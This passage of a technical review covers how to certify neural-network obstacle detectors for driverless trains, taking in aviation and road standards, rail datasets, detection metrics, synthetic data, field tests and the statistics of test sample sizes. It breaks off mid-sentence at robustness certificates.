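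The draft also excludes any software that the developers' hazard assessment places above level C on aviation's scale, which runs from level A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to level E, for failures with no safety effect. Failures that could kill someone on board normally require level A or B. The aviation and rail scales are not directly comparable, but a detector that alone protects people on a railway track would probably exceed an equivalent limit.

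Publication of ED-324 has been delayed several times. Thomas and Conrad reported that it was planned for the end of 2024. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, which ended in April 2025. By August 2025, it was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European regulator, EASA, has published its own guidance centred on "learning assurance", or evidence that developers have controlled errors in the data and training. A proposed third issue would extend it to further techniques, including reinforcement learning. Still, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

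Thomas and Conrad also discuss a more flexible proposal from aviation, the overarching properties. Instead of meeting a long list of detailed objectives, the applicant argues that the system has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people actually need. A specification that overlooks tunnel mouths fails here.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as specified. A detector that finds the person too late fails here.
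- **Innocuity:** anything in the system beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is particularly hard to show for a neural network, because reviewers cannot find unneeded behaviour by reading its parameters. The overarching properties give the applicant more freedom to choose evidence, but they do not make that evidence easier to obtain.

### What carries over to rail

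The reasoning behind ISO 21448 also applies to trains, because the way an insufficiency leads to harm is not specific to road vehicles. Rail analysts can use the four areas and STPA with little change. However, Gleirscher and colleagues note that results on obstacle detection for road vehicles do not transfer directly, because trains need to detect obstacles at different distances and must match each obstacle to a track.

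Distance makes the matching harder. If the system misjudges an object's direction by half a degree, the error in its sideways position grows in proportion to the distance:

| Distance to the object | Sideways error |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.35 m |
| 250 m | 2.2 m |
| 1,000 m | 8.7 m |

Neighbouring tracks are often about 4 m apart, so a position error that hardly matters for a car in a city could make a distant person appear to be on the next track. A person at the mouth of one tunnel might appear to be at the mouth of the tunnel beside it, and the train would not brake.

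A train also cannot steer, so its software does not have to choose a path around an obstacle. This removes much of the planning work in ISO 21448. But a train that detects someone late cannot swerve, as a car might.

The part of the standard on foreseeable misuse needs rewriting for fully driverless trains. Many of its examples concern drivers, such as one who falls asleep while supervising the automation. These trains have no driver, so analysts would have to consider passengers, trespassers and control-centre staff instead. The standard already covers remote operation where it could create a hazard.

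ISO 21448 covers series-production road vehicles, and rail approval works differently, so a manufacturer that applied every clause would still have to persuade the assessor that the standard suits trains. Thomas and Conrad expect rail to adapt the approaches of the car and aviation industries in the coming years, which would make this easier.

### The case for UL 4600

ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers more than road vehicles, so it avoids one of these difficulties. It requires a safety case, which *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) likens to a case argued in court. The aim is to minimise risk, accepting that some will remain.

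Peleska and colleagues proposed a design for an autonomous train, evaluated it against UL 4600, and concluded that certifying the whole system was feasible for metro and freight trains on open railways. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that the argument depends on dividing the train's functions. Engineers can use conventional methods to specify and verify how the train reacts to a reported obstacle and how it switches to a degraded mode when a sensor fails. Those functions can follow the usual CENELEC standards, while UL 4600 covers obstacle detection, which the CENELEC standards cannot handle.

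This division is sensible because it confines the novel argument to the part that needs it, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the detector misses few enough people. UL 4600 sets no numerical requirements that correspond to safety integrity levels (SILs), so an applicant could build a well-organised case without answering that question. Gleirscher, Peleska and a colleague therefore added a probability analysis. They concluded that a single detector based on a neural network could not reach SIL 3, and that the train would need redundant detectors.

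*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) offers methods to support verification under UL 4600 but describes full certification as not yet achievable. This is compatible with the view of Peleska and colleagues, who judged only that the standard could accommodate such a train, not that anyone has the evidence to satisfy it.

### A method designed for railways

Some researchers would rather start from the railway than adapt a road standard. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, present SACRED, a method they are developing at the University of York with support from Siemens Mobility. Their example is a hypothetical fully driverless version of Berlin's S-Bahn. They object to judging a detector by its average performance, which could hide a weakness such as poor detection at the tunnel mouth.

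SACRED has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea for the system into a model of where it will operate, and choose a critical scenario.
2. Identify hazards, sorting them into physical ones, which exist in the world, and digital ones, which concern how the computer represents the world.
3. Check the hazards with people who run the railway today and work out the best responses.
4. Rank the hazards by importance, returning to step 2 if new ones have come up.
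5. Plan for failures, including what happens if the system misses a serious hazard.
6. Compare the proposed design with technology that exists.
7. Write a safe operating concept, which sets out the limits within which the system can operate safely.

In the tunnel example, the person on the track would be a physical hazard, and the lack of contrast in the image would be a digital hazard. Step 3 is the most specific to rail. A driver who knows the line may remember that people shelter in a particular tunnel when it rains, which no road dataset would show.

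The method replaces the ODD with an operational domain model, a list of the hazards in a given area. An ODD might treat rain, darkness and rain in darkness as three separate questions, whereas the model lists only operation in rain and operation in darkness as requirements. That keeps the list short, but it could miss hazards that arise only from a combination. For example, dark clothing and tunnel mouths may each be harmless alone but hazardous together. SACRED is still a proposal. The S-Bahn system does not exist, and the 2024 paper leaves the details of the physical and digital split to later work.

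To inform their method, Hunter, McDermid and Burton interviewed eight current and former railway professionals in Britain, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff (*Insights from Railway Professionals*, 2025). The participants agreed that driving a train is fundamentally different from driving a car. A car driver mostly reacts to signs as they appear, while a train driver has to know the signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres in advance. Drivers typically take 13 to 18 months to learn their first route. A digital map can supply some of this knowledge, but probably not the experience of where people tend to trespass.

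Participants generally saw the train as one part of a larger system that includes signallers, track designers and weather forecasters. One alluded to the fatal derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland in 2020, when a train hit debris that had washed onto the track. A drain meant to prevent this was defective. Hunter and colleagues judge that detecting the debris early enough was impractical at that location, so a working drain would have been the effective safeguard. They criticise road methods for concentrating on the individual vehicle, and an analysis of the train's sensors alone would have missed the drain.

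Drivers and route designers in the study tended to regard a railway as safe because it had operated for years with few casualties, and new lines followed guidelines shaped by earlier incidents. A new kind of detector has no such record. One participant noted that closing a line also carries risk, because some passengers will drive instead. This risk affects how cautious a detector should be, but a standard that assesses one vehicle at a time has no obvious way to account for it.

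The interviews are better evidence of how railway staff think about safety than of whether automation would work. Hunter and colleagues recruited the participants through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union, whose members could lose their jobs to driverless trains. The participants had little desire to remove drivers but were enthusiastic about technology to assist them, such as displays that make signals easier to read.

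## Training data and measured detection performance

Once analysts know that a detector may miss a person at a dark tunnel mouth, its developers have to add labelled images of people standing there and retrain the network. Labelled images take the place of detailed written requirements, so an assessor has to examine them just as closely.

### Labels as requirements

A wrong label acts like a wrong requirement, as tests in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. The tests measured how well networks mark vegetation in images taken from the front of a train. The score was the area that both the network and the annotators marked as vegetation, divided by the area that either marked. RailSem19, a public dataset from 2019, mostly labels plants growing between the rails as part of the track.

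A network trained on street scenes scored 5.9% for low plants between the rails. Further training on RailSem19 reduced the score to 0.1%, while further training on images with those plants labelled raised it to 39.9%. The code was the same each time. The network trained on RailSem19 had correctly learned from its labels not to count plants between the rails.

The instructions given to annotators should be part of the requirements because they determine whether a person half hidden by a mast gets a box, and whether a distant group counts as several people or one crowd. In RAIL-BENCH, annotators can mark an object "ignore" when they are unsure what it is. This is sensible for comparing research methods, but a train may need to brake for an object that nobody can identify.

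### What an assessor needs to see

An assessor first needs to know where the data came from, including the route, weather and sensors. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) notes that RailSem19 consists of images from internet videos. Developers may be unable to establish the height, lens or exposure of the cameras used. Licences can also restrict use. *D7.6* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the European research project R2DATO that is free only for non-commercial use, so a train manufacturer would need a separate agreement.

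Label accuracy is harder to check because there are so many labels. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes 88 minutes of German recordings with about 7 million labels. Annotators first marked objects in the lidar data. Software projected these labels into the camera, infrared and radar images, and people checked and corrected the results. The infrastructure company DB InfraGO then rechecked about 5% of the data.

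If only 0.1% of the labels were wrong, the dataset would contain 7,000 errors, and they might not be spread evenly. For example, a person in a dark coat could return too few laser echoes to get a lidar label. With no lidar label to project onto the camera image, the camera label would also be missing unless a checker noticed.

If the label for a person is missing from an image, training adjusts the network to stop reporting that person, and testing counts a correct detection as a false alarm. Bätz and colleagues left one dataset of 22,302 images of pedestrians out of their comparison because its labels were systematically incomplete. Their own benchmark also needed better labels, and in November 2026 KIT, the German university that runs it, released refined ones for the tracks.

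The data must also cover the operational design domain (ODD). *D7.4* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding rural single-track lines and high-speed sections to the R2DATO recordings. Counting labels can exaggerate coverage, because the same object gets a new label in every image and from every sensor. For example, the 225 wheelchair labels in the German recordings may all be of the same wheelchair.

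The test images must be separate from the training images. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if developers divide a video at random, they test the network on nearly the same images it was trained on. Bätz and colleagues instead divided their images by place, with 1,500 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. They also keep the test labels secret so that developers cannot tune their networks to them.

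Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, drawing on the safe.trAIn project, that existing methods can deal with inaccurate labels, biased or unrepresentative data and poor data splitting. Software can automate many of the checks for these problems, but choosing a trustworthy data source depends on reviews and documentation.

### Public rail datasets

The table lists the main public datasets for obstacle detection. A frame is a single moment, which several sensors may record at once.

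| Dataset | Size | Sensors | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 (2019) | 8,500 images from 530 videos | Colour camera | Few labelled objects apart from rails |
| OSDaR23 (2023) | 1,534 frames in 45 sequences | Colour and infrared cameras, lidar, radar | Hamburg only |
| RailGoerl24 (2024) | 12,205 frames | Colour camera, plus a separate lidar scan of the site | One test centre on one day |
| OSDaR26 (2026) | 15,646 frames | Similar to OSDaR23 | Many frames nearly alike |
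| RAIL-BENCH (2026) | 2,500 images for objects and rails | Colour cameras | No class for fallen objects |
| R2DATO (2026) | A few hundred frames in eight scenes | Cameras, some lidar | No real obstacles on the track |

OSDaR23 was the first public railway dataset to combine several kinds of sensor. It has 204,091 labels in 20 classes (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, *OSDaR23*, 2023) and includes some staged dangerous situations. RailGoerl24 consists of staged scenes and has 33,556 boxes around people, according to DZSF's *Görlitz Rail Test Center CV Dataset 2024 (RailGoerl24)*. Some other datasets show people for different purposes. RailEye3D, for instance, covers people on platforms and is mainly meant for safe door operation (*RailGoerl24*, 2025).

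The datasets contain almost no real obstacles. R2DATO's labelling scheme has a class for fallen trees, animals and debris, but none of the 588 objects in Deutsche Bahn's four scenes belongs to it. Most of the objects are tracks, masts, signals, people and road vehicles. The larger German dataset, which DB InfraGO provides only on request, has 21 classes, but none for rocks or fallen trees. Animals account for about 0.16% of its labels.

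Recording more ordinary running would add examples of obstacles only slowly. On the network in the earlier accident study, a train met an obstacle about once every 770 hours. At that rate, 88 minutes of ordinary running would have about a 1 in 500 chance of including one. Companies may hold better private datasets. Digitale Schiene Deutschland reports that AutomatedTrain is collecting its own data at a Siemens test centre and on routes in Stuttgart, partly to validate obstacle detection.

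### Why average precision is not a miss rate

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision. A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with an annotator's box, commonly by at least 50%. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The scoring program ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list, calculating at each step the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct.

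Suppose the test images contain four people and the detector produces five boxes.

| Box, from most to least confident | Correct? | People found so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 of 4 | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 2 of 4 | 100% |
| 3 | No | 2 of 4 | 67% |
| 4 | Yes | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 5 | No | 3 of 4 | 60% |

In its simplest form, average precision takes the precision at each newly found person, counts zero for anyone never found, and divides by the number of people:

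(100% + 100% + 75% + 0%) / 4 ≈ 69%

Average precision combines results from all confidence thresholds, but a train has to run with one, so this score does not mean that the detector misses 31% of people. It misses one person in four if it reports all five boxes, and half if the developers raise the threshold so that it reports only the first two.

The score is also calculated per image, but safety depends on whether the system detects each person as the train approaches. In a hypothetical test, 100 people each appear in 100 images. Detector A misses 30% of each person's images, at random. Detector B finds 98 people in every image but never finds the other two. B has the higher recall, 98% against 70%. But A would miss the same person in ten consecutive images only about six times in a million, so a tracking program could compensate for its errors. B would miss 2% of people, twice the safe.trAIn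 limit, however long the train spent approaching them.

Average precision can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a box has the right size but is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, the overlap falls below 50%. The program then counts both a missed person and a false alarm, although the train might still have braked in time.

Precision is a poor measure of how often a train would brake needlessly, because it depends on how many people the test images contain. RAIL-BENCH images contain 3.5 people on average. A detector that found all of them with 99% precision would produce about 0.035 false boxes per image. At that rate on an empty track, it would produce nearly 1,300 false boxes an hour from a camera taking ten images a second, before any filtering.

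For main-line trains, Tagiew proposes measuring the distance at which a system has detected a given percentage of obstacles, along with the number of false alarms per hour, and rejects a simple yes-or-no miss rate. For example, a system might detect 99% of adults by the time they are 200 m away, with one false alarm per 10,000 hours. Tagiew treats avoiding needless stops as the primary goal and timely detection as the secondary one. A safety assessor would probably reverse that order, but needs both numbers anyway. Tagiew and Balaji point out that distance does not work for someone who suddenly steps onto the track, so the test should then measure reaction time.

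### Measured detection performance

Recent results for rail detectors are mostly average precision scores. The table gives the best scores from three sets of tests. These scores are not directly comparable because the test images differ, and the overlap rules may too.

| Test | Objects | Distance | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL-BENCH | People | All distances together | 71% |
| RAIL-BENCH | Road vehicles | All distances together | 46% |
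| RAIL-BENCH | Bicycles | All distances together | 15% |
| SynRailObs | Obstacles | 0 to 15 m | 74% |
| SynRailObs | Obstacles | 60 to 75 m | 48% |
| R2DATO | People | All distances together | 36% |

All these detectors used camera images. RAIL-BENCH includes images from various kinds of weather but combines them in its scores. It separates results by difficulty, which depends on how large the object appears and how much of it is hidden. The best detector scored 40% on easy objects and 21% on hard ones, averaged over all classes and several overlap rules.

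The results by distance come from *SynRailObs* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for training detectors. At the test site, obstacles 70 m away were smaller than 20 pixels, and with the same camera they would be smaller than 6 pixels at 250 m. Even 75 m is a short range for a train, which needs 110 m to stop from 40 km/h under the earlier assumptions.

Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, trained a detector on OSDaR23 and applied it to British images taken 400 m from green signals. It produced no valid detections. The check was minimal and a signal is not an obstacle, but the distance is relevant because a train travelling at 80 km/h needs about 400 m to stop.

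The R2DATO tests raise doubts about whether results carry over from one dataset to another. A detector trained on ordinary photographs scored 34.5% for people on Deutsche Bahn's new images. Further training on OSDaR23 reduced this to 28.1%, while further training on RailGoerl24 raised it slightly, to 35.6%. After training on OSDaR23, the detector found a few trains, having missed them all before, but it scored only 2.7% for them. Neither version scored above zero for bicycles, but the test contained only two.

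Training on rail images helped much more in RAIL-BENCH than with OSDaR23, raising the best detector's score for people from 54.5% to 71.2%. This may be because RAIL-BENCH uses images picked by hand for variety, while OSDaR23 contains long runs of similar ones. The number of images probably doesn't explain the difference, since RAIL-BENCH has 1,500 training images and OSDaR23 has 1,534 frames. However, the two tests also used different detectors, and the RAIL-BENCH test images came from the same sources as its training images.

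None of these scores can be compared directly with the 1% target. In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues took 2% as the lowest misclassification probability that image classifiers could achieve, but this is also a rate per classification, not per encounter. An assessor would need the miss rate for a stated object, distance, sensor set and kind of weather, and the false alarm rate at the same threshold. No published measurement of a rail detector appears to give all of these.

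### Staged and synthetic obstacles

Because real obstacles are rare, developers create their own. They can stage scenes on a closed track, as in the RailGoerl24 dataset. These scenes have real sensors, light and people, but the surroundings barely change and some scenes are too dangerous to stage.

Another method is to insert virtual objects into real recordings. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) adds a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an elephant to three OSDaR23 sequences. Each object must stay in the same place on the ground as the train moves and appear at matching positions in the camera images and lidar data. The resulting 1,800 frames contain only six objects and three backgrounds.

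Developers can also simulate the whole scene. R2DATO built a virtual copy of an S-Bahn line in Hamburg and placed a van, a trolley, a rock and some pallets on it. The team produced four 30-second runs, each with data from three simulated cameras and a lidar. The simulator records the position of every object, so it produces exact labels automatically. The obstacles do not move, and the team reduced the output quality to keep the simulation stable.

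Synthetic images always differ somewhat from real ones. Virtual objects may have sharper edges or the wrong shadows, and simulated lidar may not reproduce the weak echoes from dark fabric. A network could learn to detect the sharp edges, and would then do better on virtual obstacles than on real ones.

Developers can measure the gap between synthetic and real images by training one network on each kind and testing both networks on the same real images. They can also compare how a network represents the two kinds of image internally. A more direct method is to record a scene on a test track, rebuild it in a simulator and run the detector on both versions.

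Matching average miss rates are not enough to show that a simulation predicts which real obstacles a detector will miss. For example, a detector might miss the obstacle in 20 of 1,000 real scenes and in 20 of their 1,000 simulated copies, with only 5 scenes in common. The miss rate is 2% in both cases, but the simulation has predicted only a quarter of the real misses. Developers who corrected all 20 simulated misses might leave the other 15 real ones uncorrected.

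Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not show that it had dealt with this gap sufficiently, and they know of no publication that has. Developers most need synthetic data for scenes they cannot record, so they have no real data to compare it with. Even if synthetic and real data agree for a mannequin in daylight, they may not agree for a child running across the track in snow. Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026) found a similar problem in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, a survey mostly about maintenance faults. Many methods that worked well in controlled conditions did not give robust results on real railway data.

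Simulation is still useful for finding faults. If a detector misses a simulated van, engineers can stage the scene with a real one to check whether the detector misses that too. A successful simulated run is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have made the van easier to detect than a real one.

### The safe MLOps process

Developers will need to repeat this work whenever they discover a new gap in the data. MLOps joins the development and operation of machine-learning software in a continuous cycle. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) add safety work to that cycle for safe.trAIn. Their 19-stage process covers system engineering, data and machine learning, and safety engineering. The table groups related stages.

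| Stages | Evidence | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Domain analysis; hazard and risk analysis | ODD, hazards and safety goals | Choose the limits and judge the risks |
| System specification; architecture; failure and deficiency analysis | System model and trees of possible causes | Design the system and complete the analysis |
| Safety concept design | Safety requirements and an outline of the argument | Decide what evidence would be enough |
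| Data preparation | Measures of data quality and label checks | Interpret results and set thresholds |
| Model design; model training | Design records and training curves | Review the design choices |
| Model verification | Results for performance, robustness and uncertainty | Choose measures that matter for safety |
| Conventional software; integration with the model | Ordinary software test records | Review the software |
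| Virtual test field | Results from simulated scenarios | Judge whether the simulation is realistic |
| Integration with hardware | Test results on the real computer and sensors | Judge whether the system is fast enough |
| Field test | Records from real track | Decide when the software may control the train |
| Safety case development; safety assessment | Safety case and assessor's report | Judge the whole argument independently |
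| Operation; monitoring and data collection | Records of new or unsafe situations | Label them and decide what to change |

The hazard analysis would identify late detection at a tunnel mouth as dangerous. The safety concept would then require a certain level of performance there, and data preparation would provide the images. If the trained network failed verification, the team could collect more images or change the network's design. Simulated tests would vary the sun and people's clothing before the system moved to real hardware and track.

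Each time the neural network changes, software can rerun the tests and update the evidence in the safety case faster than people could by hand. However, Zeller and colleagues write that software cannot define a system architecture, and that a safety analysis is hardly possible without experts.

Zeller and Schnitzer say that experts have to set many of the thresholds, because the effect of a given data problem on the train's safety may be unknown. For example, if 3% of the labels at tunnel mouths are wrong, there is no formula for deciding whether that is acceptable. They recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists decide together. Experts also have to interpret some of the automatic results, such as three-dimensional charts of how regular the data are.

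The process organises the evidence but does not specify how much is enough. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues raised three open problems in the process: how to derive test scenarios automatically from an ODD, which measures of a network would support a safety argument, and how to reuse an earlier assessment after a change.

### The Berlin S-Bahn field test

Zeller and colleagues divide field testing into two steps. In shadow mode, the detector runs on a real train without controlling it, while engineers collect its output. If the results are good enough, the system moves to operative mode, in which it also controls the train's equipment.

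A field test announced in 2024 for the Berlin S-Bahn is part of the first step. Siemens' *Innovative obstacle detection system is being tested for the first time* describes a plan to equip up to ten trains with lidars and an infrared camera for a year. The software compares each object's position with a precise digital map to decide whether to warn the driver or brake, but during the test it only records data in the background. The aims include measuring how well the sensors perform in rain, fog, snow and dirt, and adjusting the system to avoid false alarms.

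Ten trains running seven and a half hours a day for a year would cover about 27,000 hours, enough to show whether false alarms occur every few hundred hours. But at one obstacle per 770 hours, the trains would meet only about 35 obstacles, too few to check a 1% miss rate. Someone would also have to search the background recordings for obstacles the detector did not report, because recording alone does not show misses.

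Siemens expected the system to be ready after the test as an emergency braking assistant for drivers and, combined with other equipment, to support automated driving at low speeds. No miss rate or false alarm rate from the test appears to have been published. Siemens and its partners plan to test obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn again in a follow-up project, with vehicle testing and validation scheduled for 2028.

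## Testing the trained network and how much a clean result proves

A poor detector can get through a short test without a single miss. According to *D38.4* (Europe's Rail, 2026), the train in the Dutch stabling trial met buffer stops and other trains in "several dynamic scenarios" and stopped at least 15 m away each time. If "several" means ten, a detector that missed a quarter of all obstacles would have about a 6% chance of the same result (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

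### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, and testers present it with n obstacles. If the trials are independent, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want a detector at the limit of what is acceptable to have at most a 5% chance of passing, which they call 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Testing against the safe.trAIn target of a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence takes 299 trials with no misses. A target of 0.1% takes 2,995. A detector that did not meet the target would fail such a test at least 95% of the time, but a pass does not mean that the detector has a 95% probability of meeting the target.

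When p is small, the answer is close to 3/p. Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, use the same rule in reverse to estimate that the error probability is at most about 3/n after n correct decisions and no wrong ones. They base a statistical route to approval on this rule, in which developers train the network, freeze it, and compare its decisions with known correct answers on a very large sample. The sample can come from simulation or from a train running the network in shadow mode.

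For a target of λ failures per hour, the condition becomes e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so the train must run for T ≈ 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure. The table compares ten test trains, each running 7.5 hours a day, with all the trains in the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours | Ten test trains | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 11 years | 9 months |
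| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 110 years | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 1,100 years | 78 years |

Braband and Schäbe conclude that tests and operating experience can demonstrate only low safety integrity levels, such as SIL 1. Higher levels will usually need an analytical proof, which requires a model of the process that generates the data. Engineers have built such models for computer architectures and data transmission, but it is much harder to model everything that might appear on an open railway.

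Most of those hours would contain no obstacle, so testers could save time by staging obstacles instead. If a train encounters an obstacle every 770 hours, a detector can miss about 1 in 13,000 and still meet a target of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour. Demonstrating that miss rate takes about 39,000 obstacles without a miss, and the hourly figure still depends on the accuracy of the 770-hour estimate.

### What one miss changes

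If the detector misses one obstacle in 299, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. To meet the target despite one miss, testers need enough trials that a detector at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of zero or one misses:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Misses | Trials for 1% | Trials for 0.1% | Hours for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 3.0 × 10⁷ |
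| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 4.7 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 6.3 × 10⁷ |

Testers have to choose the row in advance. If they plan 299 trials and extend the test to 473 only after a miss, the probability that a detector that misses exactly 1% will pass rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Short tests also often fail good detectors. A detector that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the permitted share, would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for a test that limits both the risk of passing a bad detector and the risk of failing a good one. With each risk set at 5%, this example requires about 3,100 trials, in which the detector may miss roughly 22 obstacles and still pass.

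Each miss counted in these sums is also a known scene in which the detector will fail again. Braband and Schäbe ask whether anyone may put a safety system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain inputs. They suspect that approval will have to tolerate some errors, since a rule that allowed none would cause trouble as soon as one occurred in operation. Retraining might correct the error, but it produces a different network, so the earlier trials no longer count. The scene that exposed the error is also useless as a test once it is in the training data.

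### Why railway tests break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they are a random sample of what the train will meet in service, and that nothing changes afterwards.

Camera images taken in quick succession are far from independent. A train travelling at 30 km/h takes 30 seconds to cover the last 250 m to a person on the track, and a camera taking ten images a second records 300 images in that time. If these were counted as separate trials, an encounter with one person would appear to demonstrate a 1% miss rate. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a simulated drive in which a car's network missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive images while low sun shone into the camera, although the pedestrian was clearly visible before and after. If each image had been an independent trial with a 1% chance of a miss, the probability of 12 misses in a row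 would have been 10⁻²⁴.

Statisticians correct for such repetition with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With 100 people, 300 images of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 images are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. Counting each encounter as one trial is simpler, but encounters are not independent either if testers use the same mannequin at the same site every day.

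In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) call independence "the crucial problem" of this kind of test. A network may not group objects the way people do, so obstacles that look varied to a tester may be much less varied to the network.

Ten test trains would need more than eight years to collect a random sample of 299 real obstacles, and about 44 years to encounter 299 people. Braband and Schäbe point out that repeatedly sampling the same recordings adds little, because it mostly reproduces the original sample. They see more promise in recombining parts of sensor recordings or simulating new data from a fitted model, if the model is suitable.

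The accuracy measured in a staged test depends on the mixture of cases the testers choose. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses mostly dogs measures 86%. For Germany's actual mixture of cats and dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to list the conditions a train can meet, estimate how common each combination is, and draw test cases in those proportions. Testers can also re-weight existing results, but this weakens the evidence. Suppose a detector passes 900 trials by day and 100 by night without a miss. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. But if 30% of real obstacles appear at night, the night trials alone allow a miss rate of up to 3% there, which raises the overall limit to about 0.9%, three times the original figure.

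Testing in realistic proportions conflicts with the advice to test every small cell of conditions equally, because rare cells would get hardly any trials. The first method is for estimating the average failure rate and the second for finding the weakest cell. Wiesbrock recognises that an average is sometimes not enough, and gives the example of a detector that misses light-skinned people with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸, which would satisfy a requirement of 10⁻⁸ even though the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock therefore wants testers to demonstrate the required rate for each group separately.

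Braband and Schäbe also require that the operating environment stay the same. No outdoor railway fully satisfies this, so evidence from a clean test loses some of its value as the line changes.

### The coupon-collector test

Gleirscher and colleagues consider simple counting unsuitable because confirming a very low miss rate requires a very large sample. They propose a test modelled on the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of coupons.

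In the test, the coupons are equivalence classes of images. Two images belong to the same class if a continuous series of small changes leads from one to the other and the network reports an obstacle at every step. For example, one car might change smoothly into a slightly different car. The car and a standing person belong to different classes if every route between them passes through images that the network classifies as clear track.

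The test has five steps:

1. Calculate the classes of the trained network.
2. Draw random obstacle images from a large database until each class has at least one. Repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is and how many draws almost always complete the set.
3. If many images fit no class, retrain the network with more images and start again.
4. Suppose that the test has overlooked a class with probability p_u. Multiply the other probabilities by (1 − p_u) so that they still add up to 1, and calculate how many draws would almost certainly include the overlooked class.
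5. Extend the test to that number. If no such image appears, conclude with the chosen confidence that the set of classes is complete.

For classes with probabilities p₁ to p_k, the expected number of draws needed to complete the set is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x))(1 − e^(−p₂x)) … (1 − e^(−p_k x))] dx

If four classes are equally common, it takes about 8 random draws on average to see each class at least once. If they make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the images, it takes about 53, because the rarest class appears on average only once in 50 draws.

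Searching for an overlooked class takes at least as many images as simple counting. To have a 95% chance of drawing a class that makes up 0.1% of obstacle images, a tester needs 2,995 draws, the same as before. In the fuller version by Peleska and colleagues, the class-based test needs 450,000 images, compared with 367,702 for simple counting. Both tests need this many images to measure a miss rate of a few per cent to within about 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. Peleska and colleagues consider a miss rate of 4% per network tolerable because their design combines several detectors.

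They divide the 450,000 images into five batches and simulate the draws. A class with probability 10⁻⁴ would have appeared in every batch, while one with probability 10⁻⁵ was absent from one batch. They conclude that any overlooked class has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. The 3/n rule gives almost the same limit, 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, without using classes. They claim that their test has the advantage of showing coverage, meaning that the images have exercised the network's internal structure, which a random sample alone cannot show.

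That advantage depends on calculating the classes, which Peleska and colleagues have tried only on small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The largest group took more than three hours to calculate. A two-megapixel colour image contains about 7,700 times as many values as one of those digits. The researchers expect the method to cope with colour images, but have not tested it on railway scenes. The digit network made the dangerous error, the equivalent of reporting a clear track when it is blocked, on 6 of 60,000 training images and 52 of 10,000 test images. The rate of this error was about 50 times higher on images the network had not been trained on.

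The coupon-collector test also needs a large database of obstacles on tracks, from which testers can draw independent samples. No public dataset is nearly large enough, and Peleska and colleagues expect to rely heavily on altered or artificial images. The test can find obstacles in the database that the network misses, but if the database contains no fallen tree, it cannot show whether the network would detect one. Wiesbrock similarly objects that a class-based method of this kind assumes the training and validation data are complete and representative, so it cannot reveal gaps or bias in them.

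### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that small changes to one image will not alter the network's answer. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define it as a radius c around an image x, such that

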